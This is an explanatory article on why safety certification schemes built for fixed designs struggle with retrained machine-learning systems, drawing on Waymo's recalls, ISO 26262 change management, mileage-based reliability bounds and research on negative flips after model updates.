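# How safety standards cope when certified systems are retrained faster than the standards are revised

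## What safety certification assumes and why retraining strains it

Safety certification means examining a product against written requirements, usually before it goes on sale. It developed for aircraft, trains, cars and medical devices, whose makers settle a design and then build it for years. Assessors therefore examine a fixed design, meaning an exact version of the product that the maker may not alter without a further check. This suits machine learning badly, because a learned model gets its behaviour from data and its maker improves it by retraining it, usually on new data, to produce a new version. Makers can do this every few weeks or months, but committees take years to revise the standards that assessors use.

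Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has run into most of the resulting difficulties. Its driving software includes learned models, and in California the company needs a deployment permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, adopted in 2026, requires an applicant to name the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds) the automated system is meant to work in, and to certify that the vehicles cannot drive themselves outside it. The applicant must also describe a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For an ordinary passenger vehicle, the rules also require at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads in the operational design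 domain.

Some later changes require the maker to go back to the DMV. The legal blog Inside Global Tech lists seven kinds, from a different level of automation to different days of operation. Each requires an updated safety case and, for ordinary passenger vehicles, another 25,000 test miles. The mileage is a light burden for a big operator, since a fleet of 4,000 cars would cover it in about six miles each.

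Waymo got its permit before these rules, but the earlier scheme also depended on a declared domain. A Waymo map shows the larger Northern California area that the DMV approved on November 21, 2025. The DMV also approved a new vehicle platform, the Ojai. The approval therefore covered a company running known vehicles in a known domain, based on the evidence available at the time. It could not cover how later software would behave.

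Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its...*, an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, gives the dates. Waymo finished deploying corrective software on November 17, 2025, and made it a recall in December. On November 6, 2026, almost a year after the deployment, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, opened a formal inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it was in place. This does not prove that the fix failed, since Waymo's fleet was growing over those months and the number of incidents could have risen even if the rate had not.

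Waymo also recalled thousands of robotaxis in June 2026 over entries into freeway construction zones, after cars had driven past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). On November 11 the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar it from freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the incidents near one such site, on Highway 101, had involved no injuries or collisions. Later that month it issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped at police hand signals (Rivers,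 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Restricting where the cars may drive is the natural response when a permit is tied to a domain, but it is imprecise if the fault lies in a particular version of the software.

### From requirements to controlled change

Aviation has the most explicit version of the ordinary certification sequence. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other firms, describes it. Engineers first define what a function of the aircraft has to do and which system will do it. In the hazard analysis, they then ask what would happen if the function failed, and grade the severity on a scale from no safety effect to catastrophic. The grade determines the architecture, such as whether the function needs a redundant backup, and how strict the development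 process must be, on a scale from E (least strict) to A (most strict). The engineers write detailed requirements, check that these are the right requirements, build the system, and verify that it meets them.

Someone other than the designers then assesses the evidence. In European rail, an independent assessor examines the system and its safety case, writes a report, and may attach conditions on how the operator runs the system. The certification authority relies on that report when it decides whether to approve the system.

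After approval, the maker can still change the system through a controlled process. The central tool is change impact analysis, which identifies the earlier safety work that a change would invalidate before the change is released. If a supplier alters the timing of a brake controller, for example, the analysis should find every requirement that mentions braking delay, every test that relied on the old timing, and every hazard whose grade was based on it. The team then redoes the affected work and keeps the rest.

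European rail law applies a common risk method to every modification, including organisational ones. Delseny and colleagues list the three ways an operator can show that the risk is acceptable: follow a recognised code of practice, analyse the risk explicitly, or compare the new system with a similar one already in service and show that the differences add no risk. The third seems well suited to retraining, because the previous version of the model is always available for comparison, but it requires the operator to know how the two versions differ.

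Some regimes also examine the company's safety management system, the audited processes by which it finds, controls and monitors risk over a product's life. A regulator that trusts those processes can leave more of the individual changes to the company, which is attractive when changes come monthly.

### Standards, regulations and certificates

A standard is a voluntary document that experts agree on, while a regulation is law. A certificate is a finding that one product, or one type of product, met certain requirements when someone assessed it.

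The line between laws and standards blurs because laws rely on standards. Aviation regulations set broad objectives, and the authorities recognise industry standards such as DO-178C, the main one for airborne software, as an acceptable way to meet them. European rail specifications cite standards by name. The link is looser for cars. A new car model must satisfy national and international rules before it reaches the market, but manufacturers adopt ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety (the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems), voluntarily and partly for commercial advantage. California's permit rules fall in between, requiring a safety case to follow "relevant standards and best practices" without giving a fixed list. Where a law relies on a standard, its requirements are only as current as that standard.

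Regulators also differ in when they check products. Under type approval, which European countries use for cars, an authority assesses a design and gives permission before sale for every product built to it. Under self-certification, the American federal system for cars, the maker declares that its product meets the rules and the authority checks afterwards, as in the school-bus inquiry. California adds a permit that must be obtained in advance, but only for vehicles that can drive themselves without a person controlling or monitoring them, even if someone must sit in the driver's seat. Cars with only driver assistance do not need the permit.

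Retraining causes problems for both type approval and self-certification. A type-approval authority has to decide whether the new version still belongs to the type it approved. If it decides too often that it doesn't, improvements, including safety fixes, are delayed while they wait for approval. A maker that self-certifies can release the new version without that wait, but the public is exposed to it before the regulator has examined it.

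The assumption that a design is fixed is unusually plain in the regulation of American medical devices, most of which need permission in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. Later changes generally require a new submission. The agency has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices under this approach, though since 2022 the law has also let makers get some planned changes approved in advance.

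### What a fixed design takes for granted

A certificate for a fixed design is useful only if several conditions hold. The most basic is that somebody has specified the behaviour, because verification means checking a product against requirements. Engineers can write such requirements for a brake controller. For a model that recognises pedestrians, they can write "detect pedestrians" but cannot write down which arrangements of pixels count as a pedestrian, so the training examples stand in for the missing specification. Delseny and colleagues treat this as a basic difference from conventional software, where instructions rather than data determine the behaviour. They also point out that the main software safety standards in aviation, rail and cars do not cover activities such as collecting and labelling data or training a model.

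Safety certification also assumes that engineers can locate a change. When a hand-written program is revised, a reviewer can read the lines that changed. A learned model depends on its parameters, often millions of numbers that training has adjusted to fit the examples. Retraining may change nearly all of them slightly, and a reviewer could not make sense of a list of those changes.

Change impact analysis also requires engineers to be able to trace the effects of a change. Under ISO 26262, developers link each safety requirement through more detailed requirements to the tests that verify them, so that a change at one point means repeating only a limited set of tests. If every output of a model depends on parameters that retraining has changed, engineers may have to repeat every test, because the retrained model can fail on cases that its predecessor handled. The white paper calls the property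 at risk maintainability, the ability to improve a system while it keeps meeting the requirements that did not change.

Finally, certification assumes that changes are rare. This assumption concerns money and time rather than engineering, and when it holds, it can make up for the failure of the others. A maker that cannot trace the effects of a change can still retest the whole product, which is expensive once every five years and may be impossible every month. The scheme therefore breaks down when changes are both untraceable and frequent.

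Ordinary software never met these conditions either. Large programs have side effects that nobody foresaw, and many of their requirements are vague. Retrained systems therefore differ from ordinary software in degree, but the difference is large.

A more promising reply is that a maker could perhaps win approval for its retraining process and then run it as often as it liked. Most current standards are already what the white paper calls process-based, meaning that a maker gains assurance by completing a prescribed development process. Approving retraining this way would require a prescribed process that covers data and training, which Delseny and colleagues found missing from existing standards in 2021. It would also require evidence that following the process reliably yields a safe model.

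### The two clocks

Filling such a gap means writing or revising a standard, and how fast that happens is one of two speeds that matter here. Most of the relevant standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sometimes jointly with its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC (2026), an edition of the procedures the two organizations share, took effect on October 5, 2026.

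A new International Standard starts as a proposal, which national standards bodies normally have 12 weeks to vote on. A working group then writes a draft. The committee circulates it for comment for eight to 16 weeks, and repeats this until its chair judges that there is consensus. It may skip this stage if the experts already agree. All the national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote on the draft, in what is called the enquiry stage. If the text needs technical changes after that, a final draft usually goes to a six-week vote. Publication follows within six weeks.

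A revision goes through the same steps as a new standard, except for the opening proposal vote. Consultation and voting take 26 weeks at the normal minimum periods, which is only a small part of the time a revision can take. The rest is spent drafting, answering comments and reaching agreement. ISO now cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months for an International Standard. In a letter to its members, ISO (2026) described this as a single, stricter timeline that replaces several earlier tracks.

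Committees in more of a hurry can publish a lesser document.

| | Publicly Available Specification (PAS) | Technical Specification (TS) | International Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| When committees use it | Urgent market need | Subject still under development | Broad agreement on the content |
| Vote to publish | Simple majority, eight-week ballot | Two-thirds majority, eight-week ballot | Two-thirds of participating members, with at most a quarter of all votes against |
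| Lifetime | Six years at most, then conversion or withdrawal | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| First review | Before the six years end | Within five years | Within five years |

All three can contain requirements. A PAS needs less broad agreement, so it can be published faster, and the six-year limit stops it from becoming permanent through neglect. A committee may start revising a document whenever it sees the need, but nothing forces it to do so quickly. After the first review, it can confirm a Technical Specification or an International Standard for up to 12 years at a time. From May 2027 each document will carry a "stability date", until which users can expect it to stay the same. This stability helps a company designing a car over five years, but it has drawbacks as well as benefits in a field whose methods change every year.

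The quick ways to fix a standard are limited in scope. A committee group must answer an accepted request for clarification within four weeks, but the answer may not change any requirement. Corrections may not update information that has merely gone out of date. ISO and IEC have special arrangements for documents that need frequent changes, including standards kept as databases. UL, an American standards organisation, maintains its standard for autonomous vehicles on a faster cycle.

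Two car standards illustrate the pace of revision. The software part of ISO 26262 was published in December 2018, confirmed in 2024 and is now due for revision (ISO, 2018), so the current text is eight years old. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, was published in December 2024 and is also already marked for revision (ISO, 2024).

The other timescale is how often a maker releases new versions of its product. Waymo's recalls offer a rough public measure. The June 2026 recall was its fourth in 28 months, according to WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026), or one every seven months on average. At that rate, about five recalls would fit into the 36 months that ISO allows a project before the approval stage. Recalls undercount releases because they include only updates that remedy a safety defect, not ordinary improvements. Over-the-air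 updates (new software sent remotely to products already in use) let a maker change a vehicle's software without bringing it into a workshop.

Individual approvals can also be slow, even when no international committee is involved. On January 28, 2026, Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan for its larger area and new vehicle. The request was still pending at the time of the June recall, and the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) granted it on August 14, six and a half months after Waymo filed.

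### Retraining and learning in use

A learned product can change in two ways. The maker can train, test and release a new version, or the product can go on learning while people use it. Delseny and colleagues call the first offline learning, which uses a frozen set of training data, and the second online learning, which uses data that arrive during operation. They limited their analysis to systems that finish learning before they enter service, as a reasonable first step towards certification.

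Offline and online learning are easy to confuse. A company may collect recordings from thousands of cars, retrain its model on them every month and send out the updated version. This is still offline learning because no car alters itself, even though the data come from use. With online learning, two units that left the factory identical could behave differently a week later, and neither would match the version that the assessor saw. A certificate for a fixed design could then cover almost nothing except limits on what the product may learn.

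Retraining by the maker is the easier problem to handle. Each release has a date and a set of parameters that stays fixed until the next, so an assessor could in principle test it as thoroughly as the first. Whether assessors have time to do so before the next release depends a good deal on how many of the old test results they can reuse.

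## How much test evidence still counts after a model is retrained

Test results describe the version of the software that was tested, so once a maker retrains the model, an assessor has to decide how far the old results apply to the new version. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) criticize current practice for tending to treat the old results as applying either completely or not at all.

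### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car has the same small probability F of causing a death in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The probability that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n, which is very nearly e^(−nF). If F were high, a long clean record would be unlikely. So to get a bound with confidence C, the assessor rejects every F that would give the clean record a probability below 1 − C. That leaves

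F ≤ −ln(1 − C) / n

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the bound is about 3/n.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they cause deaths no more often than human drivers. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance needed for 95% confidence, which is 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it. Estimating the driverless cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

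The test is also hard for safe cars to pass. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it has a 5% chance of passing. A car ten times safer passes about 74% of the time.

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, called the 400-year figure "just silly", because nothing limits a maker to 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years, and by the same arithmetic the 275 million would take under six months. The objection to the number of years is fair, but a larger fleet doesn't reduce the number of miles required. Lorenzo Strigini, the reliability researcher Jones was answering, defended the calculation as a best case, since it assumes that neither the car nor its use changes and so every mile counts. A safety claim that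 fails even under those assumptions was overoptimistic.

### A fleet that updates every six weeks

Frequent retraining rules out that best case if every update resets the mileage count to zero. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and gets a new version of its model every six weeks. Each version drives 12 million miles, so even a version with no deaths could be shown only to have a death rate below 3 in 12 million, or 25 per 100 million miles, which is about 23 times the human rate. Driving 275 million miles on one version would take more than two and a half years without an update.

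The reset matters much less for common events. The table uses Kalra and Paddock's rates for human drivers.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed at 95% confidence | Time for this fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 2.6 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 weeks |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | Under a week |

So six weeks of driving can, in principle, provide enough data to judge a version on injuries and crashes without relying on earlier versions. It can't provide enough to judge deaths unless the fleet drives about 46 million miles a week, and Jones's 100,000 cars would drive about 12 million.

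Pooling mileage across versions gives no tighter a bound on the current version than starting from zero, unless some assumption links the versions. After 23 updates without a death, the fleet has 276 million clean miles, which seems to meet the RAND figure, but the bound now applies to the average rate over all 23 versions, weighted by mileage. Suppose the first 22 could never have caused a death and the latest causes 25 per 100 million miles. The clean record would still have a 5% probability, since only the last 12 million miles carried any risk. The usual assumption is that the new version is no worse than the old ones. This is often plausible, but the mileage does not support it, so it must be justified some other way.

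### Putting a number on "no worse than before"

Bayesian inference is the natural tool for combining such a belief with test results. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities based on how the maker designed and checked the system, and updates it as evidence arrives. The textbook method requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has grounds for that much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below this value". It then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the least favourable result. The worst-case prior is a cautious reading of what the assessor can justify and, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains, need not be what they actually think.

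*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives an example with the RAND target. If an assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer than the target, 69 million clean miles are enough for 95% confidence that it meets the target, instead of 275 million. The assessor needs fewer miles because they already had most of that confidence before the driving began. Moving from 90% to 95% only raises the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of about 2.1. The 69 million figure assumes the worst case, in which the remaining 10% of probability is on a failure rate just above the target. Of all the rates that miss the target, that one takes the most clean miles to rule out.

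*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) is about the case that matters for updates, in which a new system replaces an old one and is probably better. The systems respond to demands, like the equipment that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before the new system is tested, its worst-case expected failure probability is 11%, which is too high to be useful. Ten successful tests reduce it to about 0.5%, and a thousand reduce it to almost exactly 0.1%.

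However many tests the new system passes, the worst case in this example never falls below the one in 1,000 that the assessor claimed for the old system. This limit disappears if the assessor gives some probability to the old system having no faults at all. That may be reasonable for a simple shutdown circuit, but it is hard to imagine anyone arguing it for a neural network that drives a car.

Littlewood and colleagues prove that using beliefs about an old system's failure rate as the prior for a new one can be too optimistic, even though it seems cautious when the assessor is certain that the new system is better. An improvement might turn a terrible system, which testing would quickly expose, into a mediocre one that passes the tests.

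How much the old record helps also depends on what "probably better" means. If an assessor believes that systems built the new way usually beat systems built the old way, failure-free driving by the old version at first raises confidence in the new one. Beyond a certain point, more of it lowers that confidence, because an excellent old version is hard to beat. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, avoid this effect with a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement. Under this belief, whatever the old version's true failure rate is, the new version is no worse with probability φ.

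They then show that as the old version's clean record grows without limit, worst-case confidence that the new version meets its target, before it has driven at all, approaches φ, which is the most the old record can guarantee. If φ is 90% in the example fleet and the old version's claimed rate is a hundred times below the RAND target, six clean weeks by the new version multiply the odds by about 1.14, raising confidence from 90% to roughly 91%. The assessor also needs a φ for the next update.

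The result therefore depends on the belief that the update did not reduce safety. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give a case where this belief is easy to defend. If engineers add an independent safety monitor that can only make the car brake in situations where it would otherwise have failed, the new system's failures are a subset of the old system's, barring mistakes in the analysis. A track record could also justify the belief. If a maker has checked many earlier updates in the same way and very few reduced safety, that is evidence about the next one. But someone has to find out which updates reduced safety, and if safety is measured by deaths, there are again too few miles to tell.

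Newer work has not overcome this problem. In their 2026 example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a change from winter to summer driving with the same software, which is easier to reason about than retraining a model. Assuming 90% confidence that conditions after the change are no worse, they find that 1,000 failure-free scenarios from before the change can replace about 120 from after it, and that the benefit levels off. They leave software updates to future work.

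Strigini (2025) shows in workshop slides how doubt about a safety argument affects the estimated risk. Suppose an argument puts the probability of an accident on a mission at one in 10 million, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the true figure is one in 100. The overall probability is then about one in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

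### Why retraining is not a local patch

Whether retraining warrants a high φ depends on how it changes the model. A neural network uses largely the same parameters for every input, so a fix for school buses can change its answers on other inputs. Ordinary training does not prevent this because it reduces the average error over all the examples, which, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) notes, puts no constraint on any particular example. A retrained model can therefore improve on average and still get some examples wrong that the old model got right.

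Researchers call it a negative flip when a new model gets something wrong that the old one got right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured negative flips in image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They compared two copies of the same network, trained on the same images and differing only in their random starting values. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If the disagreements split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors in 5.2% of all answers and correct as many, leaving the accuracy score unchanged. Even when they replaced a much older network with a far better one, 3% of the answers flipped from right to wrong.

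Makers can reduce negative flips. Yan and colleagues trained the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on examples the old one had answered correctly. In one experiment this cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, with hardly any change in overall accuracy. Averaging the outputs of many networks cut them to 1.70%, but needed about 16 times as many parameters. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes how other researchers keep the old model running beside the new one and choose between their answers case by case. None of these experiments eliminated negative flips, except in the trivial case of an exact copy of the old model, which brings no improvements.

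Language models have the same problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared how well successive versions of Google's Gemini and other models grade the relevance of documents to a search. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1, but it misgraded 5.7% of the cases that 3.1 had graded correctly. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, that figure was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another, so a check that uses a single prompt could miss more than half of the new errors. Google released the Flash models from 3.5 to 3.8 within three and a half months.

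If engineers could predict which answers an update will break, they could concentrate their retesting there. This would be something like change impact analysis for learned models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested signals taken from language models as they answered multiple-choice and mathematics questions, and found none that worked in every setting.

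These percentages are not crash rates, because a car sees the same pedestrian in many successive camera frames, usually with other sensors as well, and one wrong label rarely matters. But the experiments do undermine the subset argument. A retrained model's failures are not, in general, a subset of its predecessor's, so the maker can't use the easiest justification for a high φ and has to find another.

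### Evidence that arrives faster than deaths

Makers of self-driving cars do not rely on counting deaths. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, thought repeating a full road-testing campaign before every periodic update would probably be unaffordable. They proposed releasing a car once sound engineering and as much testing as practicable give a reasonable expectation of safety, then using road data to reduce the remaining uncertainty. *CUBICS* (2026) also rejects relying on mileage alone and estimates failure probabilities separately for different situations. That seems sensible, although dividing the data by situation leaves less for each.

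The easiest check to run on a new version is a regression suite, a stored set of scenarios that every version must pass before release. A maker whose cars have driven past stopped school buses can add those scenes and run them every time. This protects well against old mistakes coming back. For new mistakes, the zero-failure bound applies again. Passing 10,000 scenarios shows a failure rate below about 3 in 10,000 only if the scenarios are drawn in the proportions in which they occur on the road, and suites built from past incidents are not. Suites also lose value if their scenarios leak into the training data, which Koopman and Wagner list as a known bad practice that can happen by accident.

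Replaying logged driving tests the new version on a huge number of real scenes, including ordinary ones that nobody would think to put in a test suite. But the recording cannot show what would have happened if the new version had acted differently. If it brakes where the old one kept going, for example, the driver behind would have reacted too. Testers then have to simulate the rest of the scene with a model of the other road users. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, accept that this can give plausible answers but warn that the answers depend on the model. The same problem affects judgments about the car's own interventions, since a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary.

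Full simulation can supply billions of miles between updates, more than enough for the 3/n formula, but those miles are evidence only about the dangers the simulator includes. Koopman and Wagner imagine a campaign of 10 billion simulated miles, based on 100 million miles of recorded driving and checked against 10 million miles of road tests. An event that occurs on average once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings, and running the simulator for longer would not add it. There may be a great many different events this rare, and together they could account for most of the risk.

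Leading indicators are measurements, such as the number of near misses, meant to warn of accidents before they happen. Near misses are much more common than deaths, so even a version used for only six weeks produces enough of them to analyse. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, ties some of these measurements to claims in the safety case and calls them safety performance indicators. But near misses may not reliably predict deaths. Among human drivers there are about 70 reported injuries for every death, but the ratio may be different for a driverless car and may change when the maker retrains the model. A version that brakes earlier might have fewer near misses in ordinary traffic and still be worse at recognising a person lying in the road. The logs also need to separate false alarms from missed hazards. Salako and Muhammad show that counting the two together can lead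 to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use the records cautiously.

Staged release means giving the new version to a few cars first and to the rest if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues calculate how confident this can make an assessor that a limited amount of future driving will be free of accidents. If an assessor is 92% sure beforehand that a system will never cause an accident, a clean period of operation supports 95% confidence in a further period with five times as much driving. It isn't credible that an ordinary driverless car will never cause an accident, but a very low accident rate has nearly the same effect over a short time. In their example, one test car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. After three clean months, the assessor can be 90% confident that nine cars will drive for about another 4.3 months without an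 accident. This assumes the assessor was already 80% confident of a low accident rate, so again much of the final confidence comes from the prior.

The calculation also assumes that the cars do not change. With updates every six weeks, the software would be replaced long before the 4.3 months were over. Bishop and colleagues say that the method can still work with frequent upgrades if the maker shows convincingly that the changes do not reduce safety, which again depends on φ. They add that repairs to machine learning systems cannot be assumed to help, and that the failure rate might go up and down from one repair to the next.

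Staged release is still worth doing because it limits how many people a bad update can reach, but it catches large regressions much better than small ones. If 5% of the example fleet runs the new version for a week, it drives 100,000 miles. A week without a crash then shows only that the crash rate is below about 3,000 per 100 million miles, roughly 16 times the reported human rate.

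## ISO 26262 and functional safety for a fixed design

For ordinary software, the shortage of miles between updates matters less because carmakers can show safety another way, by following the functional safety standard ISO 26262. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the reasoning behind the standard's software rules, which is that if engineers develop software rigorously enough, the remaining risk from its faults will be acceptably low. Engineers don't have to measure the failure rate, but they do have to document each step of their work on a design, from identifying each hazard to testing the finished software, and that documentation applies only to that design.

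### From a hazard to a release

The chain starts with the item definition, in which engineers describe what the system under development (the "item") does, where its boundaries lie and what they assume about its surroundings. For a system that keeps a car in its lane on the motorway while the driver holds the wheel, the item consists of a camera, a computer that finds the lane markings, and a motor that turns the steering.

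In the hazard analysis and risk assessment, engineers work out how a malfunction could hurt someone. They estimate the severity of the harm, the probability of being in a situation where it could happen (exposure), and the ability of the people involved to avoid it (controllability) (ISO, 2018). These estimates determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding).

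Suppose the lane-keeping system suddenly steers out of its lane at 120 km/h. People could die, so the severity is S3, the highest class. The car spends more than a tenth of its driving time on motorways, so exposure is E4, also the highest. If fewer than 90% of drivers could correct the steering in time, controllability is C3, the worst class, and the result is ASIL D. In the standard's classification table, as long as none of the three numbers is zero, a sum of ten gives D, nine C, eight B and seven A. A lower sum requires only ordinary quality management.

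Suppose the steering motor is physically too weak to overpower a driver, so that at least 99% of drivers could hold the car in its lane. Controllability improves to C1, the sum falls to eight and the hazard is rated ASIL B. A torque limit in the system's own software would not lower the rating, because engineers have to classify the hazard as if the item had no safety mechanisms. The estimates also leave room for judgment. The consultancy Kugler Maag points out that controllability refers to average drivers, so engineers must first define an average driver.

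Each hazard leads to a safety goal, which here is to prevent unintended lane departure. The goal has the same ASIL as the hazard, and so, normally, does every requirement that engineers derive from it. They assign these requirements to the camera, the computer and the motor, refine them into hardware and software requirements, build the parts, and test them in increasingly large assemblies. The ASIL determines how strict this work must be. For example, the 2011 edition of the standard's software part made no recommendation about independent parallel redundancy at ASIL A or B, recommended it at C and highly recommended it at D. A maker may use other methods if it can justify them, and may depart from a requirement if its rationale for doing so has passed evaluation.

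The confirmation measures before release are reviews of the main documents, an audit of the process, and an assessment of whether the item achieves functional safety. At ASIL D the assessor must be independent of the department that did the work, but can work for the same company. The safety case combines the argument and the evidence, and a formal decision then releases the item for production.

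### How a change moves through the standard

Part 8 of the standard covers configuration management and change management. Configuration management means the team can identify and reproduce every document, test and piece of software, and trace the differences between versions. Under change management, someone files a request, engineers analyse its impact, and an authorised person decides whether to go ahead. If they approve the change, the team updates the affected work and verifies it again.

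Engineers do the impact analysis at two levels. For the whole item, they decide whether it is a new development, a modification, or an existing item in a new environment. For a component they want to reuse, they check whether it can still meet its safety requirements in its new context.

Suppose the maker of the lane-keeping system replaces the weak steering motor with a stronger one. The C1 rating depended on the old motor, so the engineers have to revisit the hazard classification. The hazard goes from ASIL B to ASIL D, and so do the requirements that follow from it. Software that nobody has changed may now need stricter verification, because the team developed it to the lower level. This is expensive, but the engineers can see what they have to redo and why.

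Retraining the lane detector doesn't change the hazard classification, the safety goal or most of the requirements, because leaving the lane is as dangerous as before and drivers are no better at correcting it. But the team loses its evidence that the detector meets those requirements.

*The missing link* (2021) proposes a safety case for perception components that takes advantage of this. Its structure depends on the perception task and hardly on the model, so retraining directly affects only the lowest-level claims, which bound the component's errors. Engineers rerun the tests on the same datasets, and the bounds higher up can be recalculated automatically. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, also automate the impact analysis. They tag the parts of a safety case and express each piece of evidence as a number or a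 logical formula, so a query can highlight the evidence that a change has invalidated. Their example is a camera-based emergency brake on a factory vehicle.

Both proposals could save a lot of documentation work, but the new evidence still has to be good enough. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) expects some regression testing to show that a retrained algorithm performs at the same level as the old one. Average scores alone can't show this, because they hide the negative flips that Yan and colleagues measured.

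### What carries over to learned components

Two analyses from the University of Waterloo examine how well the 2011 edition of the standard fits machine learning. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) found five areas of the standard that machine learning affects, all in hazard analysis or software development.

ISO 26262's definition of a hazard covers only harm from malfunctions. A driver who trusts a capable assistance system too much may stop watching the road even though nothing has malfunctioned, so Salay and colleagues recommended a broader definition. They were less worried about failure analysis because, although learned components can have new kinds of faults, for example in the training data, the resulting failure is still a wrong output for some input, as with most software.

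Salay and colleagues saw a more serious problem in using training examples instead of a specification. They recommended relaxing the demand for a complete specification when the task involves perception, and adding requirements for training data and fault tolerance.

The remaining two areas are the scale on which makers use machine learning and the software techniques that the standard prescribes. Of the 34 techniques for individual software units, about 40% did not apply to learned components at all. For example, the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose does not apply to a neural network. Salay and colleagues suggested stating the intent of such rules, in this case to make the implementation easier to understand, without prescribing a technique.

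In their 2018 report, Salay and Czarnecki went through the software part requirement by requirement. They counted 83 required methods and calculated what share of the verification and testing methods remained usable, giving highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones. For an interpretable model without a specification, 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remained. For a model with a specification but no interpretability, the figures were 26% and 97%. They did not calculate scores for a component that lacks both, such as a neural network that recognises pedestrians, but these could be no higher than 26% for verification and 52% for testing, the lower figure in each case.

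| Area of the software part | Verdict for learned components | Proposed adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Coding guidelines | Generally not applicable | Prefer models that people can interpret |
| Safety requirements | Partly applicable | Write the strongest partial specification possible, plus requirements for the data |
| Error detection and handling | Applicable | Combine different models, or add programmed safeguards |
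| Unit design principles | Not applicable | None yet; accepted principles are missing |
| Unit testing | Generally applicable | Check why each test passed or failed |
| Coverage of the code by tests | Not directly applicable | Use substitutes, such as how many neurons the tests activate |
| Verification of the finished unit | Generally applicable, but depends on interpretability | Check the model against the partial specification |

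Salay and Czarnecki also proposed 12 new requirements. Under one of them, engineers who can fully specify a safety requirement should write an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. They cannot fully specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but they may be able to specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres". Detecting every obstacle includes detecting every pedestrian, which is enough if the car only has to avoid them, but not if a collision is unavoidable and the car has to choose what to hit. Other requirements cover checking the data, choosing a model, and showing that the features the model relies on are causally connected to its output.

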